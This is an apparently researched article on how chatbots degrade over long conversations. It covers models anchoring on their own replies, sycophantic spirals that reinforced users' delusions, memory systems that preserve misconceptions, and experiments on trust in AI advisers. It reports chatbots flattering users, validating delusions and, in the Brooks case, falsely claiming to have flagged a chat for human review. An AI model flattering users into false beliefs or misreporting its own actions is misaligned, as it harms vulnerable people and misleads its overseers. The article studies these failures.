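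The tasks probably explain the difference. In the running-sum test, every message contained all the information needed for the next step, and the rule never changed. A model that reasoned could work out the answer without relying on its old replies. In Laban's test, the model at first had to respond without enough information. Reasoning can then make a guess more detailed without making it more accurate. The reasoning models' replies were on average 33 per cent longer than the others', and Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the longest replies had lower scores than those with the shortest.

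This does not fully explain the last turn, when the model has all the facts and could start again. It would first have to detect that the new message makes its previous answer unsuitable to build on. Tack and colleagues suspect that training rarely teaches this, because it mostly rewards models for using everything they are given. None of these experiments tested that idea directly.

### Simulated users and real conversations

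Laban and colleagues think their test probably understates the problem, because their simulated users always stated the goal first, eventually gave every detail, and never gave up or misunderstood the model. But real users can also help in ways the simulated ones rarely did. A person who sees an invented chocolate croissant among Andrew's pastries will probably object before the model builds on the mistake. The simulated users also revealed only one fact at a time, but the experiment with two pieces shows that this alone does not explain the drop. Liu and colleagues rearranged the pieces into a logical order and still found large losses, so an unnatural order alone does not explain it either.

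Most real conversations with chatbots seem to depend less on earlier turns than Laban's tasks do. Huang and colleagues studied 350 of them and judged that 36.4 per cent of the messages after the first could be answered without any earlier text. They then had four models answer the messages again with different amounts of history, and used GPT-5 to judge which answers were better. For three of the four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary produced answers about as good as those given with the full history, or better. Keeping only the latest exchange did equally well by this measure. Removing all the chatbot's replies lowered quality modestly, and removing everything before the current message lowered it a lot.

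The last two results show why a system cannot simply delete its own replies. One user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", a complaint that made no sense without the system's list of references.

These results mainly show that a chatbot can often do without the full text of its old replies, not that removing it makes ordinary answers much better. The conversations were only five to ten turns long, and in the main test the earlier replies came from the original chatbots, so the models were mostly reading another system's words. Removing the replies worked somewhat better in a separate test where the history contained the models' own replies.

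The 39 per cent figure applies to tasks with several requirements in which each new detail can change the whole answer, so it does not mean that the same share of ordinary chats go wrong. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete request through a chat did so only 34 per cent of the time. Some real conversations therefore end with less information than the simulated ones did.

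### Comparing the repairs

The table compares the main remedies. The rows come from different models and tasks, so the gains are directly comparable only between rows with the same starting score.

| Remedy | Model and task | Before | After | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model it can ask questions (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 60.2 | 93.0 |
| Repeat all the user's earlier messages at every turn (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
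| Recap at the end (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| New chat with all details in one list (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| Mediator (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, four tasks | 48.5 | 72.6 | about 91 |
| Train the model to ask questions (Chen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 44.3 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Train against inertia (Chen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 44.3 | 65.4 | 78.2 |
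| Train on changing requests (Tack and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, maths | 64.0 | 76.0 | 94.0 |

Starting a new chat works best and needs no new technology. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested with both methods, scored 84.4 on the plain lists and 73.9 with the mediator, although the two experiments differed in details such as the order of the pieces. But the user has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong and know all the requirements by then. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to collect everything the user has said and pasting the result into a new chat. The user should check the result first, since summaries of long conversations often drop conditions.

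A recap saves the user from starting again, but the model's old replies remain in its context. The recap in Laban's test was also unrealistically well timed, because the software could identify when the user had finished. Repeating every earlier message at each turn avoids this timing problem but helped GPT-4o much less than the recap did.

The poor results for clarifying questions are weak evidence of how useful such questions are to real people. The extra instruction raised GPT-4o's score on Python by about 7 points and lowered it on software commands by 6, so the small average gain combines larger effects in opposite directions. The simulated user could also reveal only one detail per message, however good the question, whereas a person could answer several questions at once.

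Chen and colleagues' training method uses the model's own performance on complete requests as a guide. They first select conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the information in one message. The model then writes several final replies, and each receives the reward

R = V + α × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and α is a small weight. p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the original model would have assigned to each token of the reply if given the complete request without the conversation. A reply therefore scores higher if it is correct and resembles what the original model would have written given only that request.

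Rewarding correct answers in conversation produced most of the gain. On maths problems revealed piece by piece, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 63.8 to 80.3 per cent with that reward alone and to 85.7 per cent with the second term added. Although the researchers trained only on maths, Qwen3-4B also improved on Python, from 37.0 to 55.2 per cent. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would improve a leading model.

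Developers can also train a model to wait to answer until it has enough information. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this raised the share of performance that Qwen2.5-7B kept when instructions arrived gradually from 55 to 76 per cent, about the same as the 74 per cent with their own method. Waiting cannot help when a request looks complete but contains a mistake that the user corrects later. In maths tests with such corrections, Chen and colleagues' method raised the same model's accuracy from 66.9 to 82.2 per cent.

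## Long conversations in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief

In the tests just described, the model was misled by its own early guesses, but a false belief can also start with the user. Suppose a man writes that he may have found a flaw in the encryption that protects banks, and the chatbot replies that the idea is promising. He takes this as a second opinion and writes back with more confidence. The model then generates its next reply from a transcript in which both sides already accept the idea. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, can therefore reinforce itself over a long conversation.

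### Why agreement can pass for evidence

Suppose the man gives his idea odds of 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so he doubles the odds each time it agrees. After n agreements the odds are 2ⁿ to 100. The seventh agreement takes them past even, to 128 to 100, a probability of 56 per cent. After 14 agreements he is more than 99 per cent sure.

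His mistake is the factor of two. The correct factor is

P(chatbot agrees | idea is true) / P(chatbot agrees | idea is false)

If a chatbot always agrees, its agreement should leave the odds that the user's idea is true at 1 to 100, however long the conversation lasts. If it agrees with 90 per cent of true ideas and 75 per cent of false ones, each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.2, and it would take 26 agreements to bring them above even. Even that number is too low, because the calculation treats the agreements as independent. The model's first agreement is part of the input when it generates the second, so later agreements may add almost no evidence.

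### A formal model of the loop

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes about the chatbot. She starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current confidence. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. With probability π it reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it honestly reports a piece picked at random.

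The user assumes every report is honest, so each one multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the claim it supports. Once she has received 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one, she is 99 per cent sure that the false claim is true, which is the researchers' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Very few users reached the threshold with an honest chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them, because their first opinion was equally likely to be true or false and every reply confirmed it. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a flattering one.

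Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose truths that suited the user. Warning the user that the chatbot might flatter her also helped. A warned user soon noticed constant flattery, but a chatbot that flattered moderately (π between 0.1 and 0.5) still caused more spirals than an honest one. For warned users, a chatbot limited to true statements was more dangerous than one that could make things up, because selective truths are harder to detect.

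The model shows that flattery can produce a firm false belief without illness or poor reasoning, but not how often this happens. The simulated user has no friends, books or other sources to consult, and she starts at even odds, whereas a user who began by thinking the claim unlikely would spiral less often. The simulated chatbot also responds only to her latest opinion, while a real chatbot's replies also depend on its own earlier agreement.

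### From Bing's turn limits to the Brooks case

Microsoft limited the length of conversations in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In long chats, the chatbot had declared its love for one tester and made hostile remarks to others. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and capped chats at five turns per session and 50 turns per day. It began to relax the limits within a week. Five turns would have left the man in the example at odds of 32 to 100, still doubtful, but he could have raised the idea again in a new session.

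In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after users complained about its excessive praise. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model too sycophantic and went back to an earlier version. It did not retire GPT-4o until 2026. ChatGPT also began to draw on past conversations in April 2025, as Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*.

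The best-documented case began that May. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian, to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet's security and that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Brooks had at times suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued, much as some of Chandra's warned users did.

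When Brooks finally rejected the story, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It claimed to have marked the chat for human review, and repeated this when he questioned it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not mark chats for review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored.

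In August 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew, because parts of the model's safety training might weaken. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its planned changes included referrals to crisis services and human review when a user signalled a risk of physical harm, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

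### Lawsuits against OpenAI

In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included delusions, dependency and suicide. According to Fortune (2025), Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT was a useful "resource tool" for more than two years before it changed without warning and induced his delusions. The amended complaint from Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents him, alleges that he had no previous mental illness and that OpenAI deliberately curtailed safety testing. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

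Another suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions over months of conversation and told him that his mother was a threat (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). On 13 April 2026 a federal judge allowed a related suit by Soelberg's estate to continue, although OpenAI had argued that it should end because the family had also sued in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

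Also in April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged her former partner's delusions and helped him produce false clinical reports about her (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). A judge soon ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. The order was interim and did not decide whether her allegations were true. In February, a California court had coordinated several similar cases in a single San Francisco proceeding, according to Tech Justice Law Project.

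In a suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company pointed to risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT and to more than 100 times it had told him to seek help. Courts may also have to consider the role of earlier illness in the cases involving delusions.

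### What affected users' chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, most of them GPT-4o users. A language model labelled the messages and, on a sample, agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. It labelled 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient.

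The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 in another. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sycophancy, which includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener might. More worryingly, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The researchers had no logs from unaffected users, so they could not tell how unusual any of these rates were.

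Conversations lasted more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot implied it was sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to prompt them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to logs from 19 affected users to find out who was influencing whom. In the model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for the effect to halve. The last column gives the average effect, accumulated over many messages, as a multiplier on the odds.

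| Influence | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | about 3 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | about 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | about 1.5 times |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | about 1.3 times |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a longer-lasting effect on its later ones, and this effect was the largest overall. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to keep an answer they can see is their own. It also suggests that a chatbot can keep a false belief going after the user has stopped pressing it.

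The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. But Mehta and colleagues caution that one message can predict another without causing it. For instance, if a user sets up a science-fiction story at the start, delusional replies may cluster because the story continues, even if none of them leads to the next.

### Whether a longer history makes a model worse

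Researchers can test the effect of history by giving several models the same conversation and changing how much of it they see. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) did this in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, using a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot in the transcript goes along with him. Five other models then answered worrying messages from Lee after seeing none of the conversation, 50 turns of it or all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risks such as accepting the delusion or adding to it.

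GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro also got worse, and Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored low on risk overall, and their replies became more protective as the history grew. A long transcript can lead a model to continue in the same way, but it also contains more signs that the user is unwell. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how developers trained the model. The study used only 12 messages at all three lengths, with one reply to each, so it supports the two opposite patterns more strongly than the exact scores.

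Real conversation histories produced smaller changes. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from affected users' conversations to newer models. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies were delusional. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero, but with 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

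In other experiments, the effect of a conversation levelled off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three open models' predictions departed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. They fitted the change in this drift from one turn to the next as

change = a + b × current drift

If b is negative, drift stops growing on average when it reaches −a/b. For example, if a were 4 and b were −0.2, drift would settle at 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4, and restating the user's goal during the conversation lowered it to 17.6.

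*AMEL* (2026) reports a similar plateau. Models judged an item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, 90 per cent of which were the same. The resulting bias was no greater after 50 judgements than after 5. Dongre's conversations lasted only about ten turns and concerned tasks such as keeping to a writing style, so neither result shows that delusional conversations stabilise. A plateau can also be harmful if the chatbot settles into agreeing with everything.

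### Stored memory and agreement

Stored memory can carry a false belief into a new conversation without the objections that came with it. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated short chats in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. The model received either the full chat, notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it, or no earlier context. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer, given without context, to the one that matched the user's misconception.

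| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The notes tended to preserve the user's claim and leave out the chatbot's correction. With Mem0, whether the chatbot in the original chat had supported or criticised the user made almost no difference. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent. The large gap between moral and scientific questions may arise because a note about someone's moral views looks more like a preference to respect than a false statement about chemistry does.

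Real users' histories had more varied effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how readily five models sided with a user who asked for personal advice. A memory profile drawn from the student's chats increased this agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable even with an artificial history, so personal information about the user was not the only cause.

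Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's memory feature. The experiments show that memory can increase agreement, but not that it contributed to the cases reported in 2025.

### How common such cases are and what causes them

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in 2026, that would be about 630,000 people. Nicholls and colleagues point out that delusional beliefs are not especially rare in the general population, so many of these people might have been ill without ChatGPT. They also cite a similar rate of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Claude. The scoring guide in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes replies that confirm a conspiracy theory as fact in this category, so it is wider than psychosis.

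Counts of reported cases are much smaller. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports submitted to the group by affected people or those close to them. Raters found delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. People submitted these reports because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among all users.

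The reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4 per cent of cases, but this figure is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, the share was 54.7 per cent, although only 8.4 per cent had a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This followed GPT-4o's sycophantic update and ChatGPT's expanded memory, but the number of users was also growing, and press coverage may have prompted more people to come forward.

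A clinical review, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, considers it equally plausible that existing vulnerability comes first and leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose drug use played a part in his illness. A chatbot that presented his experiences as a spiritual awakening may also have contributed. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would settle whether chatbots can cause them, but it would be unethical, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) still treats a causal link as unproven.

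### Countermeasures and their measured effects

The clearest measured improvement comes from newer models. The next table shows how often three kinds of behaviour appeared in the original replies in the *DelusionEval* conversations and in GPT-4o's and GPT-5.4's replies to the same messages.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
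| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or close personal bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |

The first column exaggerates the progress because the researchers picked these conversations for their harmful replies. GPT-4o itself did much better on a second attempt, though this may be partly because the original chats included memories or instructions that the replay lacked. Comparing the last two columns avoids most of this problem and still shows a large drop. Progress was uneven across companies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1 per cent of its replies. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning level made no statistically significant difference.

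These tests sent messages directly to the models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the ChatGPT app could behave differently from the same model accessed directly. In its audit, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o and referred users to outside help more appropriately, but was still sycophantic and seldom pushed back.

None of the experiments described here tested break reminders. A reminder may give someone time to sleep or speak to a friend, but the transcript is the same when they return. A session limit removes the old text, but stored memory or the users themselves may bring the belief back. Some of the people studied by Moore, Anthis and colleagues developed elaborate rituals for carrying "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

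Memory systems are easier to correct. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy without making recall of facts less accurate, either by including the chatbot's replies when the system extracted its notes or by storing a summary of the whole exchange. Software can also monitor the user's messages. In simulations reported in *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language grew over time, but it grew much less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to a running score of how delusional the user's messages were.

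A chatbot can also advise the user to take a break from it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a user who gradually became psychotic. The three Claude 4.5 models recommended a break on 23 to 28 days. GPT-5.1 recognised the illness but never recommended a break, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised the illness.

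Claude Haiku 4.5 began urging a break on the third day, when the messages described only mild oddities. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature, and a real user might have dismissed the warning before it became necessary. The simulated user could not follow the advice or resent it, because the script was fixed.

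## What experiments show about users' trust over repeated exchanges

The cases above are extreme, but ordinary users can also believe a chatbot too readily. Their trust might grow as they get used to a system, start high before they have used it, or rise and fall with its accuracy. In the most detailed experiments so far, people relied heavily on an AI adviser from the first conversation and relied on it less only after seeing that its earlier answers had been wrong.

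### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with a similar design. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size (the answer is day 9). In the first two experiments, participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

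Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, one at a time, and answered each again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, true or false. All five conversations stayed in its context, so it could refer back to them. Participants were warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often the participant switched.

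Some participants would switch answers without any persuasion. The researchers estimated this chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the original answer. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was 95 per cent confident would switch 2.5 per cent of the time.

### Results with and without feedback

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, 95 per cent switched to the helpful adviser's answer, 80 per cent to the mixed adviser's and 61 per cent to the unhelpful adviser's. The researchers had chosen a final question each student was unsure about, so the chance rate was about 40 per cent. The unhelpful adviser therefore still had a clear influence, even though it had been wrong all four times.

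The second experiment left out the feedback, and the adviser's track record then made no difference. Among 128 students, 90 per cent switched to the helpful adviser's answer, 88 per cent to the mixed adviser's and 89 per cent to the unhelpful adviser's.

The third experiment made people harder to persuade by ending with the question each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without reasons. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

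| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers seem to have done little to put people off a bad adviser. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer one.

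The 67 per cent is the share of students who gave up a correct answer they were almost sure of because an adviser with a perfect record contradicted it. Judged by outcome, this is overreliance. But switching was also sensible, because the feedback had shown every student that they had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions and that the adviser had been right on all four.

Feedback therefore taught people which adviser to follow, but it did not help them recognise when a good adviser gave a wrong answer. This matters for long conversations, in which a model's accuracy can fall after a good start. The closest match in the experiment is the helpful adviser that fails on the fifth question, and seeing its early answers confirmed as correct seems to have made people easier to mislead.

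Even without feedback, students noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. But noticing bad arguments did not make them more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

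Across all four experiments, arguing for the right answer gave the AI adviser an advantage only when the participant already had a firm opinion. When a participant was 50 per cent confident, the adviser was about 1 point more successful arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. At 90 per cent confidence, the difference was about 17 points. This offers limited protection, since people often consult chatbots about things they do not know. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

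### Hints, human advisers and first impressions

In the third experiment, conversations changed 42 per cent of final answers and one-line hints changed 17 per cent. On the main measure, however, a good track record helped hints about as much as it helped conversations. People may learn that a source is usually right without developing any rapport with it. If so, the model's arguments would add a separate persuasive effect.

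The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with other participants acting as advisers, and everyone received feedback. The researchers recruited 386 people online, a more varied group than the students. Across all the conversations, people's final answer matched the AI adviser's 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. On the final question, 90 per cent switched to the answer of an AI with a perfect record, compared with 55 per cent for an AI that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

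This does not show that people trust AI more than human experts, because the human advisers were arguing for assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. The AI's messages were also four times as long. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those with an AI recognised it.

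Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it. After four successes the rate was 90 per cent, not a significant rise. But the AI defended the right answer more often in the first conversations than in the final ones. With a fairer baseline, the rate rose from 74 to 90 per cent, which was just significant, although another method of comparison fell short of significance. A good record may therefore increase reliance somewhat, but most of the reliance seems to be present from the start.

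Participants' opinions of the adviser did not always match what they did. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent of them took its final advice.

The result without feedback comes only from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The fourth experiment had a broader sample but gave everyone feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and few probably cared much about the puzzles. They had five short conversations in one sitting, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards. The advisers argued for false answers on purpose, whereas a chatbot's ordinary errors are accidental and may be easier or harder to spot.

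### Trust over days and weeks

In a much longer study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave thousands of American voters a chatbot with web search, voice and file upload, and paid them to do weekly tasks such as planning trips. Over the first four weeks, their average rating of trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and only people who stayed active went on to the main experiment.

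Over a shorter series, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found no sign that reliance changed with experience. They had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three. People were no more or less likely to agree with the chatbot on later questions, and whether its first answer had been right made no detectable difference either. This fits what Jones and colleagues found when people received no feedback.

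A chatbot that remembers its users might build more trust. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent retrieved details from earlier conversations and opened each new one by mentioning something the student had talked about before. After each session, the students rated familiarity, comfort with sharing personal matters, how well the agent remembered them, the quality of the conversation and their enjoyment.

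Only comfort with sharing rose reliably, by 0.081 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points from the first session to the last. Students who felt better remembered in one session tended to feel more comfortable sharing in the next. Because every student used the agent with memory, the study cannot show that memory caused the change. The study also did not measure whether students believed what the agent told them. People may confide more in a system without trusting its facts more, although confiding gives it more information to store and use later.

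The students noticed when the agent's memory failed. One said that after the agent forgot their cat's name, they stopped trying to build a relationship with it and treated the sessions as speaking practice.

### Conversational style, warmth and personal details

The ELIZA effect suggests that people may trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent one question from a prepared list and received false information in a reply that varied in how conversational it was. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the highly conversational replies seemed more credible, even when they made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. With only one question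 per person, the experiment shows an immediate effect of style rather than trust that developed during a conversation.

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth in their six-question experiment. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and a friendly closing. When the answer was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. But warmth did not significantly lower participants' accuracy on those questions, so the practical harm is less certain than the increase in agreement.

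The same three researchers found no such effect of warmth in another experiment (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026, *Personalized to Persuade*). They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not explain its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Its arguments were the same in every version.

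Neither warmth nor personal context changed trust. The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal context made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while adding both brought it back to roughly the plain version's level. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that references to someone's hobby may seem odd from an assistant with an otherwise cool tone.

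None of this affected the decisions much. In every version, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat, while only 9.5 per cent of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. There was no correct decision, so the switches were not necessarily mistakes. No group decided twice without a chat, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway. Still, decisions shifted substantially away from expert advice even when the assistant had no personal touches.

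Warmth may matter more when people answer factual questions they cannot judge than when they weigh arguments. The neutral chatbots in both experiments also scored above the midpoint for warmth, so the extra friendliness may have added little. Current chatbots might already have most of any advantage that friendliness brings.

Flattery may also make people more likely to agree with an AI. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's opening message contained flattery. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may have appeared in conversations that were already going well. GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, flattered people much less than the earlier GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive, so flattery was not essential.

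### Returning to the chatbot's first answer

Users can also stick too closely to a chatbot's first answer, much as models stick to their own. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people clicked, scrolled, typed and copied while solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip.

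People whose finished work contained more of the chatbot's errors tended to skip the task instructions, paste in large blocks of text and keep going back to its reply. Some hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, then used the wrong answer anyway. Those who caught more errors usually read the task first, checked the reply and then worked more independently.

This resembles anchoring, but the experiment did not give different groups different first answers. People who found the tasks hard may have both returned to the chatbot more often and missed more errors. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set a time limit, which would encourage copying its answers.

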